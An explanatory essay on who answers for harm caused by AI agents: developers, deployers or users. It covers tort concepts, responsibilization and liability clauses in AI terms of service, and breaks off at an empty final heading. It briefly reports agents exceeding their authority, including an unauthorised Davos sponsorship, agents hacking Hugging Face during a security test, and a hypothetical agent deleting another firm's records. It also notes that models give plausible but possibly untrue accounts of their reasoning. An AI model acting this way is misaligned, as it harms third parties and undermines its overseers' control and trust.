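# Who bears responsibility when AI agents cause harm: developer, deployer or user

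## What does it mean to answer for what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making purchases or changing files, as well as producing text. When an agent causes harm, several parties may have contributed: the company that trained the underlying model, the company that built the agent product, the organisation that deployed it, and the person who gave it the task. Contracts, courts, statutes and moral philosophers divide responsibility among these parties in different ways, and some of these divisions leave the injured person with nobody to claim compensation from.

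### From instruction to action

Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft before deciding whether to send it, but an agent can act without waiting for such a review. If told to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference, it may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and buy the ticket, as Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026). The agent splits the user's instruction into smaller goals, selects tools (a web search, a payment form, a command that deletes files), checks the results and revises those goals as it goes. At any of these steps, it can do something the user didn't intend or the developer didn't anticipate.

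Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the human's "goal autonomy" from the agent's "solution autonomy". The user chooses the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, which can include calling on other agents. Problems often arise from what the instruction leaves out. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that it is impractical to specify every situation in advance, so the agent works from an incomplete description of what its user wants.

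Yao retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised an attempt to get into Davos, but not a sponsorship. Heyneman both gave the instruction and lost the money. Cases in which someone else bears the loss are harder.

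### The chain of parties

In an invented case, a small accounting firm gives its clients access to an agent that handles routine paperwork. One client asks it to "clear out my old files." The agent finds a shared storage folder that it has permission to open, picks out the files with old dates and deletes them. Some of them are the records of another company, which has no backup and loses $200,000. That company has no contract with the firm or with anyone who made the agent, and it never agreed to the agent's use.

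| Role | In the example | What it decides | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company that trained the model | How the model behaves in general | That anybody uses the model to delete accounting files |
| Agent builder | The software company that turned the model into a filing agent | Which tools the agent has, and whether it asks before deleting | Weaknesses the model developer kept to itself |
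| Deployer | The accounting firm | Whether to use the agent, and which folders it can open | How the agent selects the files it deletes |
| User | The client | The task and its wording | How far the agent's access reaches |
| Third party | The other company | Nothing | That the agent exists |

The model developer and the agent builder are both developers, and the difference matters only where they control different things. Sometimes one company fills several roles. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a security test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source platform. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, Hugging Face was the third party, and there was no outside user.

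The last column of the table is awkward because, as Reed and colleagues argue, no single party in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works. Companies keep what they know about risks confidential, or do not realise that they have created any. Other risks appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the model might tend to treat any file with an old date as unwanted, the builder's deletion tool might not distinguish between private and shared folders, and the firm might have given the agent broad access. Each of these might be harmless alone, but together they could wipe out another company's records.

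### Labels that shift

The names for these roles change from one document to the next, and a careless reader can end up blaming the wrong company.

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count freelance work as professional, so a freelance translator who uses an agent to handle paid jobs is a deployer. The same person is likely to be a "user" in the agent's contract. For example, the company behind the assistant ai.com titles its contract *User Terms and Conditions* (2026). *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine AI coding tools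 and finds that they make users responsible for the output, however much of the work the agent did on its own.

If the translator asks the agent to plan a family holiday, they are not a deployer under the AI Act for that task, but their label under the contract doesn't change. If a company hires the translator to run an agent on its behalf and under its control, the company is the deployer, and neither the translator nor the company's employees are separate deployers.

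The AI Act calls the developer a "provider". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) divides the regulated chain into model providers, system providers and deployers, which correspond roughly to the model developer, the agent builder and the accounting firm. Article 3 of the Act has no defined term for the company that lost its records.

Scholars also use their own definitions. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a company that adapts a model for a particular purpose, and "user" for what the AI Act calls a deployer. A recommendation that "the deployer should pay" would therefore mean that the accounting firm pays the $200,000 under the AI Act's definition, but that the software company pays it under theirs. The "deployer" and "developer" fields in incident databases follow other definitions too, so *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigned roles from the text of the AI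 Act instead.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

"Responsible" can mean that someone caused the harm, had the task of preventing it, deserves blame for it, has to explain it, or has to pay for it. Different parties can be responsible in these different senses, though people often assume that the senses go together. In the accounting example, suppose the agent builder had received complaints that its agent strayed into shared folders, and sold it to the firm without a warning. Suppose also that the client had accepted terms requiring it to cover any claims arising from the agent's use.

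The client's request helped to cause the loss, but so did the actions of everyone else in the chain. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened but for what a party did. Without the model, the product or the firm's decision to use it, the records would still exist. Because so many parties meet this test, it does little to single out any of them.

Preventing the deletion was most clearly the accounting firm's task, because the firm chose which folders the agent could open. It might have tried to pass that task on, for instance by telling clients to check every deletion themselves. Scholars call this responsibilization, which means making individuals manage a risk that an institution managed or could manage, and leaving them with the blame and losses when they fail.

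Most of the blame belongs to the builder, which knew about the fault and kept quiet. The client seems to have done nothing wrong by typing five ordinary words. If the builder hadn't known about the fault either, there might be nobody to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The other company will want an explanation and will probably ask the accounting firm first, but the firm may not have one. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation generally assumes an organisation can explain its own failures of control. Here, though, the builder and the model developer hold much of the relevant knowledge. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, because a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning on request, whether or not that account is true.

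If a court ordered the builder to compensate the other company, the builder could point to the terms and demand that the client reimburse it. If the terms held up, the client would pay, despite having the least control and hardly any blame. Or an insurer might pay, though it had no part in the events.

People arguing about AI liability often confuse causing harm, being to blame for it and having to pay for it. Someone who says "The user gave the instruction, so the user should pay" hasn't explained why causing the harm should mean paying for it. Similarly, someone who says "Nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody should pay" is assuming that people should pay only if they are to blame. Either conclusion might be right, but it needs its own argument.

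### Four legal terms

The other company has no contract to rely on, so its claim depends mainly on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which doesn't require an agreement between the parties. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, covers English law on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The law firm Slaughter and May summarises it in *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

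Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused the harm by doing so. The deletion alone would not prove that the accounting firm was careless, so the other company might argue that a careful firm would have kept the agent out of shared folders.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Its best-known use is for defective products. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States, a person harmed by a product can claim against anyone in the supply chain, and the defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. Courts usually disregard how careful the manufacturer was, although they judge some design claims by a test that resembles negligence. It is unclear how well these rules fit AI agents, since software has features of both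 a product and a service. The English rule is narrower, covering only death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce thinks it probably matters for AI only when the AI is inside a physical product, such as a household appliance. It seems unlikely to cover a company's deleted records.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by another, as an employer has for an employee. On the Taskforce's reading of English law, the accounting firm cannot be vicariously liable for its AI agent, because an AI tool is not a person and so cannot commit the wrong that the firm would answer for. The firm could be vicariously liable for a member of staff who used the agent carelessly. Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, are more open to comparing the agent to an employee. They suggest that as agents become more autonomous, negligence combined with vicarious liability may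 suit them better than product rules do.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Unlike the other three terms, it comes from a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users of its AI model, Claude, to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use. This includes claims over "Actions", the terms' name for things the software does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating other software. If a stranger harmed by one of those actions sued Anthropic and won, Anthropic could try to recover the money from the user. An indemnity determines which party to the contract bears the loss, but it does not by itself pay the stranger anything.

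### Ownerless harm

Sometimes the victim bears the loss, either because no one is liable or because the victim cannot identify, sue or collect from whoever is liable. Both cases are called ownerless harm.

Sometimes no one is liable. Suppose the builder tested the deletion tool properly, the firm restricted the agent's access, and the client gave a sensible instruction, but a fault that no reasonable party would have foreseen still wiped the records. A negligence claim fails because nobody was careless. Slaughter and May explain that, unless a contract provides otherwise, the risk of harm without fault typically "lies where it falls". The other company therefore bears its $200,000 loss, even though the courts and lawyers may have made no mistakes.

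Now suppose the firm was careless, and a court orders it to pay the full $200,000. The firm has $30,000 in the bank and no insurance. It is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money or insurance to pay what a court would award. The other company collects $30,000 at best. The remaining $170,000 is ownerless harm too, because the company has a legal right to it but will never collect it.

A victim may also be unable to find the right defendant. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes an agent that distributes a task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what made the decisions. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, consider platforms where agents absorb strategies from thousands of other agents, each with its own developers and users. Such harm may be impossible to trace to any one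 person's choices. In some of these cases no one was careless, and the victim may have no way of telling them from cases where a careless person exists but cannot be found.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Strict liability could give the other company a claim even where everybody had been careful, but the firm would still be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance could provide the money, but an insurer that covers only the firm's legal liability owes nothing when the firm is not liable. Neither remedy helps much if the victim cannot work out whose agent deleted the files.

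## What is responsibilization, and when is it fair to hand a risk to individuals?

An accounting firm that leaves its clients to check an agent's deletions is handing a risk to individuals, as governments did with crime decades earlier. Criminologists and sociologists have argued about this practice, called responsibilization, since the 1990s. It is fairly easy to recognise when an institution has done this, but harder to judge whether it should have.

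### Crime control in Britain

In 1964 the British government published a policy paper called *The War Against Crime*, which assumed that the state could win. By the mid-1980s, official documents routinely admitted that government agencies couldn't control crime by themselves. *The Limits of the Sovereign State* (Garland, 1996) explains that ministers wanted to stop promising that the state would keep everyone safe, but doing so openly was likely to be politically disastrous. One response was to persuade other people to prevent crime, which Garland calls the "responsibilization strategy".

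The simplest technique was publicity, such as advertisements and leaflets meant to make householders feel a duty to protect their own property. The government also promoted Neighbourhood Watch, in which residents look out for crime on their own streets, and set up organisations such as Crime Concern to start local prevention projects. Officials persuaded car manufacturers to build in better security, and showed city-centre retailers how fear of crime was affecting their trade. One of the harsher proposals was to threaten shops with the cost of prosecuting shoplifters so that they would do more to prevent theft.

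Car manufacturers and retail firms are organizations with some power to prevent crime. A 1980 study that Garland quotes recommended starting with whoever had "the competence to reduce criminal opportunities effectively", then asking whether they had a responsibility to act and whether anyone could enforce it. Applied consistently, this test would often assign responsibility to a product's maker rather than its owner. A steering lock fitted at the factory protects every car sold, including those whose owners ignore advice on preventing theft.

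Garland argues that the state took on more work over this period rather than simply getting rid of it. The police, courts and prisons kept their traditional functions and grew, while central government gained the extra work of coordinating, funding and persuading everybody else. Garland calls this governing at a distance. Where it succeeds, the state becomes more powerful, because it now influences how shops guard their stock and how families lock up at night. But success was far from guaranteed. Garland notes that political enthusiasm for Neighbourhood Watch was much greater than its record in preventing crime justified.

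Under this arrangement, citizens took on new duties, and the idea of the state as their main protector grew weaker. An institution can therefore hand over a task without handing over much power.

### Individuals, markets and insurers

Garland cites the criminologist Pat O'Malley, who found police policies shifting crime prevention on to the individual and the market, and similar shifts in pensions, welfare and health care. For example, when a personal savings account replaces a fixed pension promised by an employer, the worker bears the loss from bad investments instead of the employer.

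O'Malley (1992), in *Risk, power and crime prevention*, argues that the success of such methods depends largely on the political programmes they serve, rather than on how well they work. O'Malley and Hutchinson (2007), in *Reinventing Prevention*, attribute the growth of crime prevention to insurance companies together with "neoliberal" government, a loose term for politics that favours markets and individual choice over state provision. Insurers have a financial interest in their customers' locks because they pay out for burglaries.

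*Responsibilisation in Governmentality Literature* (Juhila, Raitakari and Hansen Löfstrand, 2017) quotes O'Malley's definition of responsibilization, which covers both tasks that an institution used to perform and tasks that previously "would not have been recognized as a responsibility at all". The second kind fits AI agents. Supervising software that buys plane tickets is a new job that no one has neglected, so the question is who should take it on.

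Responsibilization can apply to companies too. In *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education*, Ross, Priyadharshini and colleagues credit the sociologist Ronen Shamir with coining the term in 2008, although Garland had used it twelve years earlier. By 2008 the discussion had reached corporate social responsibility, the codes and programmes through which businesses voluntarily take on moral duties. These can strengthen the case for leaving a problem to markets, even though they may look like a restraint on markets, because a company that appears to regulate itself seems to need less outside regulation.

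### What cyber security has in common with fire

Handing a risk to individuals is not always wrong. Most people accept, for example, that they should lock their own front door. *Is the Responsibilization of the Cyber Security Risk Reasonable and Judicious?* (Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to tell the acceptable cases from the others.

They begin with two marks of a responsibilized risk. Individuals have to take precautions, and if something goes wrong anyway, they have to accept at least some of the blame and all of the consequences. Home computer security has both marks. Governments such as those of Britain and the United States issue a lot of advice, some of it contradictory, but someone whose computer is attacked gets little official help recovering and may well be told they should have been more careful.

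News coverage of the WannaCry ransomware attack in May 2017 showed the habit of looking for a careless individual. The attack locked people out of their files and demanded payment, and some of the first reports blamed a user for falling for a fraudulent email. That was wrong, so journalists blamed Microsoft for failing to fix a weakness in its software. Microsoft had released a fix, and the blame moved to Britain's National Health Service for not installing it, then to the government for underfunding the health service, then to the intelligence agencies, and eventually to North Korea. Renaud and colleagues think the reports missed the main point, that several failures had combined.

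Under their two tests, responsibilization is reasonable if individuals can be expected to have the knowledge and skill to manage the risk, and judicious if one person's failure doesn't spread harm to many others. A demand that fails the first test is unfair to the person who receives it, while one that fails the second endangers other people, including those who took every precaution.

Burglary passes both tests fairly well. Locking a door takes no expertise, and if someone forgets, the loss falls on them and not on their neighbours, even if the police catch the thief. The police still respond, though, and the courts prosecute. Renaud and colleagues class burglary as a mainly individual risk, yet its victims get far more public support than people whose computers are hacked.

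Fire fails both tests, and societies learned this slowly. At first, communities left fire prevention to individuals. Laws later required people to clean their chimneys regularly, but people busy earning a living had little energy left for it. Authorities eventually paid for specialist firefighters. Today governments also set building codes and prosecute people whose criminal negligence starts a fire. Householders still have to be careful with candles, but the whole street's safety no longer depends on it.

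Renaud and colleagues place other risks on the same two dimensions:

| Risk | Does managing it take specialist knowledge? | Who suffers if one person fails? | Who manages it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | No | Mainly that person | The householder, with police and courts afterwards |
| Smoking | Usually | Mainly the smoker | The smoker, with official advice and laws on second-hand smoke |
| Household waste | No | The community | Householders, using a public collection service |
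| Fire | Yes | The community | Public bodies, with precautions by householders |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Other device owners too | Mostly the device owner |

The last row is the exception, because cyber security resembles fire but is treated much more like smoking. Someone might sensibly copy their files to a backup disk but leave it plugged in, not knowing that ransomware will encrypt the backup too. A criminal who gets into one person's email can then send harmful software to all their contacts, who will probably trust the sender.

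The comparison is good evidence that ordinary users need help, but weaker evidence that responsibilization has caused cyber crime to flourish. Renaud and colleagues judge the policy a failure largely because of the number of successful attacks, which could have risen for other reasons, and they don't compare countries that manage the risk differently. A national cyber security service would also struggle to do what a fire brigade does, since many attackers are abroad.

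Failing both tests doesn't mean that individuals should have no role. Driving takes skill and endangers others, yet governments let ordinary people drive. They require a driving test, enforce traffic rules and set standards for roads. Governments could do something similar for people who run powerful AI agents, though it would be strange to put someone through this who only wants to use an agent to book a cheap flight.

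### Objections to the concept

Many people want responsibility and use it well. *Responsibility in Medical Sociology* (Rier, 2022) reviews research on illness and repeatedly finds that patients accept some responsibility for their condition and researchers treat this as a problem. Rier thinks the patients often have good reasons. Taking responsibility can give people dignity and a sense of control, and someone who is already ill can't wait for a fairer society. It can also save lives. Even a scholar who wrote at length about the risks of responsibilization acknowledged that appeals to responsibility helped reduce HIV transmission among gay men and people who inject drugs.

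Rier reports that cigarette consumption per person in the United States fell by nearly three-quarters between 1970 and 2015. As Rier says, millions of individual decisions contributed to the fall, but so did taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free buildings. The figure doesn't separate their effects, and personal responsibility may work best when institutions make the responsible choice easier. Not everybody welcomes the burden. Rier also cites unemployed men who said they lacked the resources to live as health advice expected, and parents who felt overwhelmed by deciding whether their children should have a vaccine and wanted professionals to share the decision.

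Some critics go further and argue that a transfer of responsibility can be liberating. Krüger (2022) argues this in *Visibilising the neglected*, a study of German disaster management. That is plausible where people gain real influence over decisions, but it's hard to see how someone is freed by being responsible for a computer system whose workings they can't inspect.

A second objection is that the concept can make any duty look like an imposition. In one study that Rier discusses, a woman with HIV said that people like her had caught it because they picked up a needle or had sex with the wrong person. The researchers called this self-righteousness and traced it to stigma and a lifetime of discrimination. They might have been right, but if people who reject responsibility are resisting an unfair system, and people who accept it have absorbed the system's values, then nothing anyone says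 could count as evidence that a responsibility is fair. Rier objects that this reasoning denies people the ability to make moral judgements about their own lives.

The best reply is that the two marks Renaud and colleagues propose show only that somebody has responsibilized a risk, not that this was wrong. Burglary has both marks to a considerable degree, yet few people object to having to lock their own doors. Whether the arrangement is fair depends on the tests, which a responsibilized risk can pass or fail.

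Other critics dispute where responsibility comes from. Rier points out that feminists, AIDS activists and self-help groups demanded a larger role for patients because they were tired of doctors deciding everything, though much of the literature blames neoliberal governments. Rier quotes the sociologists Rose and Lentzos, who write that "strategies of responsibility have no single political allegiance". Rose and Lentzos contributed to *Competing Responsibilities*, a collection of essays on kinds of responsibility that challenge the neoliberal kind or exist alongside it. *Sharing Responsibility*, an editorial in the journal *Public Health Ethics*, describes a survey in which some Norwegians strongly supported both social and personal responsibility for health.

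These critics are probably right about the history, but a duty with admirable origins can still fall on someone who cannot carry it out. The same editorial summarises the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that people have very unequal capacities and circumstances for making responsible choices. Levy would focus more on holding to account whoever determines how these are distributed. For AI agents, that would include the companies that decide what a user can see and control.

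### From citizens to customers

Garland wrote about a government and its citizens, so the concept needs some adjustment for AI agents, where the relationship is usually between a company and its customers.

Marketing scholars have already applied the idea of responsibilization to consumers. *Creating the Responsible Consumer* follows initiatives at the World Economic Forum and identifies four stages in making consumers responsible for social problems. Roughly, influential people recast a social problem as a matter of individual choice (personalization), experts lend the idea authority (authorization), companies sell products for acting on it (capabilization), and consumers come to see themselves as the ones who must solve the problem (transformation). The green consumer and the financially literate consumer both emerged this way. The same process could easily produce an "AI-literate" user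 who knows how to supervise an agent.

Both marks of a responsibilized risk also appear in AI products. ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that this shifts the work of verification to users. Contract terms shift the consequences to them as well. Treude found coding-tool terms under which use is "solely at your own risk", and *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) reports that every set of terms it examined made users solely responsible for outputs without explaining how to control those outputs.

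Companies often present the burden as freedom. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom in how they use AI and to trust them to be responsible with it. Renaud and colleagues describe governments doing something very similar when they offer people choice and advice, then leave them with the outcome.

Garland's point about power also applies to AI agents. A company that makes its users responsible still decides what the agent can do and when it asks for permission. The company can also change the model overnight or suspend an account. If anything, the imbalance is greater than in Garland's case. The British government turned to householders partly because it had failed to control burglars, whereas a developer designed the agent that causes the harm, even if it couldn't foresee every use.

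The analogy doesn't extend to money, because a company profits from creating the risk, whereas the British government earned nothing from burglary. A developer might sell more subscriptions if its agent interrupts people less often, and if customers pay for the resulting mistakes, it has less reason to add the interruptions back. *Big Tech, the State, or You?*, which considers who is responsible for addiction to generative AI, gives technology companies a key role partly because they "stand to gain most". A company that profits has revenue to spend on prevention and can build the cost of accidents into its prices. Profit alone doesn't prove that it should pay, though, since shops profit from selling kitchen knives and don't compensate everyone who gets cut.

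Most customers can refuse the risks of using an AI agent, for example by booking their own flights, whereas nobody can opt out of living in a society with crime. This ability to refuse is the strongest argument for letting a company hand risks to its customers by contract. An adult who understands the risk and accepts it in return for a cheaper or more convenient service has made a bargain, and forbidding it would be paternalistic.

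The strength of that argument depends on the customer. Someone who doesn't know how an agent fails can't weigh the risk, and switching to a competitor achieves little if its terms are the same. An employee whose manager introduces an agent may have no practical way to decline. Consent can justify leaving customers with their own losses, but it can't justify leaving a loss with someone who was never a customer and had no choice, such as the company that lost its records in the accounting example.

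An indemnity in a contract can also leave a customer paying for somebody else's loss as well as their own, whereas a burglary victim who ignored official advice about door locks lost only their own belongings.

### The concept in research on AI

Few scholars have applied the term responsibilization to AI, though the underlying complaint is common. Ross and colleagues do so after running creative workshops with 22 young people aged 13 to 18 at three British schools. They write that nobody had yet explored the concept in relation to AI in education, and they warn against suggesting to pupils that the safety and ethics of generative AI depend on their own choices and knowledge. They also cite a 2023 American survey in which 78% of adults trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data, while 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference, so some evidently felt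 both capable and powerless.

Research may also encourage the habit. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) examines the language of studies of generative AI in higher education and finds that they hardly mention AI companies when discussing responsibility. The studies attached roughly half of the obligations to things like policy, curriculum or assessment, and phrased about a fifth impersonally. A phrase such as "responsibly using GenAI" gives the student a duty without mentioning the university that bought the system or the company that sold it.

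Maitra and colleagues don't use the term, but they reach a similar conclusion. They worry that arguments about personal virtue crowd out arguments about regulation, because public debate can cover only so much. They accept that some users have serious duties, such as lawyers, whom courts have rightly penalised for citing cases that AI invented. A lawyer has the training to check a citation and a professional duty to do it, so this responsibility passes the first test.

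Experts mostly don't place the burden of AI risks on individuals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, the typical rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible across nearly all of 24 risks. Users were rated no higher than "moderately" responsible, and the people affected by AI were usually rated "minimally" or "moderately" responsible. According to the study, affected people lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risks. These ratings are informed opinion about who should act, not evidence of what would happen if they did. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 11.6% of participants said that end users should address some of the harms, often by checking what the AI produced. According to that study, some of these demands are undue because users have little information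 about the limitations of most models.

*Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of research on responsible generative AI, defends the opposing view. It argues that users should stop being passive consumers and become "systemic guardrails". Developers would be responsible for transparency and for how well the model is aligned, and users for how they operate it and what they do with the results. The argument has some merit, because careless users can cause harm even with a well-behaved model. But the survey also reports that 74% of organisations use generative AI while only 26% have a formal strategy, and that end users routinely inherit the risks. These findings seem a better reason for organisations to adopt a strategy than for their staff to act as guardrails.

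Much of this work concerns AI that produces text. Agents make Renaud and colleagues' second test harder to pass, because they can harm strangers before their users have reviewed anything.

### Three questions for any division of responsibility

Renaud and colleagues' two tests are easy to adapt to AI agents, and to companies as well as individuals. But they mainly address who should take precautions, so a third question is needed about who can afford the damage. A householder who forgets to lock the door might lose a television, while the client who typed "clear out my old files" could face a bill for $200,000.

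**Can this party control the risk?** A party can control a risk only if it knows how the agent might fail, can change or stop the agent, and has enough time to do so. An "approve" button gives a person some of that power, but they may still not know how the agent might fail. Whether people can supervise agents in practice is an empirical question.

**Does its failure hurt others?** A party's informed agreement to take a risk counts for a lot if only that party suffers, but for much less if strangers do. Strangers can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful user, so somebody else should provide a safeguard. The party that failed is still at fault, as a reckless driver would be.

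**Can the party bear the cost?** A party might pay from its own funds, through insurance, or by spreading the cost across many customers through its prices. A party that can't do any of these is judgment-proof.

The answers can point to different parties. In the accounting example, both answers count against leaving the loss with the client, who had little control over the deletion and probably couldn't pay for it. The firm is a harder case because it had much more control than the client but too little money to cover the loss.

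## What do terms of service say about who answers for an agent?

The accounting firm and its client had probably settled part of this question before the agent deleted anything. Anyone who signs up for an AI agent accepts terms of service, usually without reading them, that divide future losses between the provider and the customer. Providers word these terms differently but mostly rely on the same few clauses.

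### The clauses that move risk

If the client complained that the agent did its filing badly, the builder would probably point to the words "as is" in its terms. When a company sells something, the law often holds it to promises it never wrote down, such as that the product is fit for its purpose. An "as is" clause tries to remove those promises. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, which examined the terms that six generative AI services offer to consumers in the European Union, found disclaimers of quality in all six. None of the companies described the specific features a customer would get, and all of them could change the service without notice. A customer therefore has little basis for complaining that an agent failed to do something, and an agent that now asks before deleting files could stop asking without warning.

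Another clause in OpenAI's terms, quoted by Treude, requires users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", with human review where appropriate. This duty suits text much better than file deletion, because the files are gone by the time the customer has anything to evaluate. It also lets the company answer later complaints by saying that the customer should have checked.

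All six consumer services had clauses making users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, and liable for both, particularly when a third party complained. None of the companies accepted liability for either. Anthropic's users also bear the risk of the software's actions.

Liability caps limit what a company owes if it is found liable anyway. Anthropic's consumer cap is the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. Loyal Agents (2026), a review of the duties that AI companies accept towards their users, reports a similar $100 figure for xAI, which makes the assistant Grok. Google's cap is the greater of $200 or 12 months of fees. Walmart's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit liability to the fees the customer paid in connection with using its sites over the previous six months, with no minimum. It is unclear whether the price of groceries counts as a fee.

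An indemnity moves money the other way, from the customer to the company. Treude found that Replit, a coding platform, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use. Cursor's indemnity is narrower and covers only claims that arise from unauthorised use, content the user submits, or breaches of the law or other people's rights. If the agent builder had copied Replit's clause, it would only need to show that its loss resulted from the client's use. Under Cursor's clause, it would have to argue that deleting the records violated the other company's rights, which is plausible, but the client could dispute it.

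Acceptable use policies list things customers must not do, such as producing illegal or harmful content. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it might do something on the list that its user never asked for. The user could then lose the account and might also owe an indemnity, since Walmart's and Cursor's indemnity clauses both cover misuse in some form. xAI's consumer terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's safety, legal or material rights, or well-being. A user who asks an agent to sort out a tenancy dispute might break that rule without noticing.

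### A $100 cap and a $200,000 loss

Suppose the agent builder had a $100 liability cap like Anthropic's in its terms with both the firm and the client, neither had paid more than $100 in fees, and the client had agreed to an indemnity as broad as Replit's. The table shows the most a claimant could recover on each claim if it won and a court enforced the clauses as written, which it might not.

| Claim | Amount claimed | Clause that applies | Most it could bring in |
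|---|---|---|---|
| The client asks the builder to pay for files of its own that the agent deleted | $5,000 | Liability cap | $100 |
| The firm asks the builder to cover what a court has ordered it to pay the other company | $200,000 | Liability cap | $100 |
| The other company sues the builder directly | $200,000 | None, because it signed nothing | $200,000 |
| The builder, having lost that case, asks the client to reimburse it | $200,000 | Indemnity | $200,000, if the client has it |

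Replit's obligations are capped at $100, but the indemnity wording that Treude quotes sets no limit on what the customer may owe. If the customer can't pay, Replit has to absorb the loss itself, so the indemnity is not very reliable protection for the company.

The cap can also hurt the other company, which never agreed to it. The firm had only $30,000 in the bank. Without a cap, it might have recovered much of the $200,000 from the builder and passed it on. With the cap, the firm gets $100, so the other company collects at best $30,100 and bears the remaining $169,900. It could sue the builder directly, but it would need to prove its own claim, and it might be hard to find out that the builder knew of the fault.

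### How common are these clauses?

Three studies have compared terms across companies. Treude's covers 14 documents from nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently coded the clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use, and resolved ambiguous ones through discussion. All nine companies gave programmers ownership of the code the agent wrote and made them responsible for the problems it caused. The companies differed more in their indemnities and liability caps.

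The same pattern in all nine documents is informative, but the sample is a little uneven. Some of the documents are general platform terms that happen to cover an AI feature, and the only one for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a service-level agreement from 2023, so not all nine reflect a considered position on agents.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* has the most detailed method. Its researchers archived 21 documents from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat in November 2025, and two people separately read each service's terms to answer 59 questions. In 57 cases only one of them reported the relevant information, and in 29 more they reported different things, so an adjudicator with experience of legal terms reviewed the text with them. If trained readers with a list of questions disagreed this often, ordinary customers are unlikely to work out what they have accepted. Finding the documents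 also took effort, and the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page.

Loyal Agents examined the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 19 April 2026. It found that all four shift risk to customers without mentioning whether the company owes them any special duty. Its other three categories were for terms that expressly deny such a duty, terms that neither deny it nor shift the risk, and terms that accept defined duties such as loyalty or care. Paid plans, including the premium version of Grok at about $30 a month, allocated risk in much the same way as free ones.

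All three studies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. They also examine companies' terms rather than their conduct. A company might never enforce an indemnity against an ordinary customer, if only to avoid bad publicity. Still, the samples cover both consumer assistants and professional coding tools, and none of the studies found a consumer service that accepted responsibility for its agent's mistakes.

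### Delegation written as use

Treude's most useful observation is that, in these clauses, the companies implicitly treat what an agent does as an extension of what its user intended, so that delegating a task counts as using a tool.

This made sense when the software suggested a line of code for the programmer to accept or reject, but it makes less sense when an agent plans a job, changes 40 files and runs the result. Treude suggests recording responsibility separately for starting a task, approving a plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. In the accounting example, the client started the task, nobody approved a plan, and the builder's product carried out the task using access the firm had provided. A contract could reflect those differences, whereas typical consumer terms would assign all the responsibility to the client. Treude offers this as a direction for research, and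 somebody would still have to work out how much of a loss to assign to each stage.

There is a decent argument for treating delegation as use. If a manager sends an assistant to buy office chairs and the assistant picks ugly ones, the shop can normally hold the manager to the purchase. Otherwise shops would be reluctant to deal with assistants. But under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the manager accepts this risk in return for duties the assistant owes, such as loyalty and reasonable care.

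Consumer AI terms generally make the user answer for the agent's actions, but Loyal Agents found that none of the four companies expressly accepted a duty of loyalty in return. It proposes that companies voluntarily take on defined duties, such as asking for confirmation or managing conflicts of interest. It also points out that a company building a product on someone else's model could accept these duties to its own customers even if the model developer did not. For instance, the agent builder in the accounting example could promise that its agent would ask before every deletion, and accept liability if the agent did not.

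### What changed in 2026

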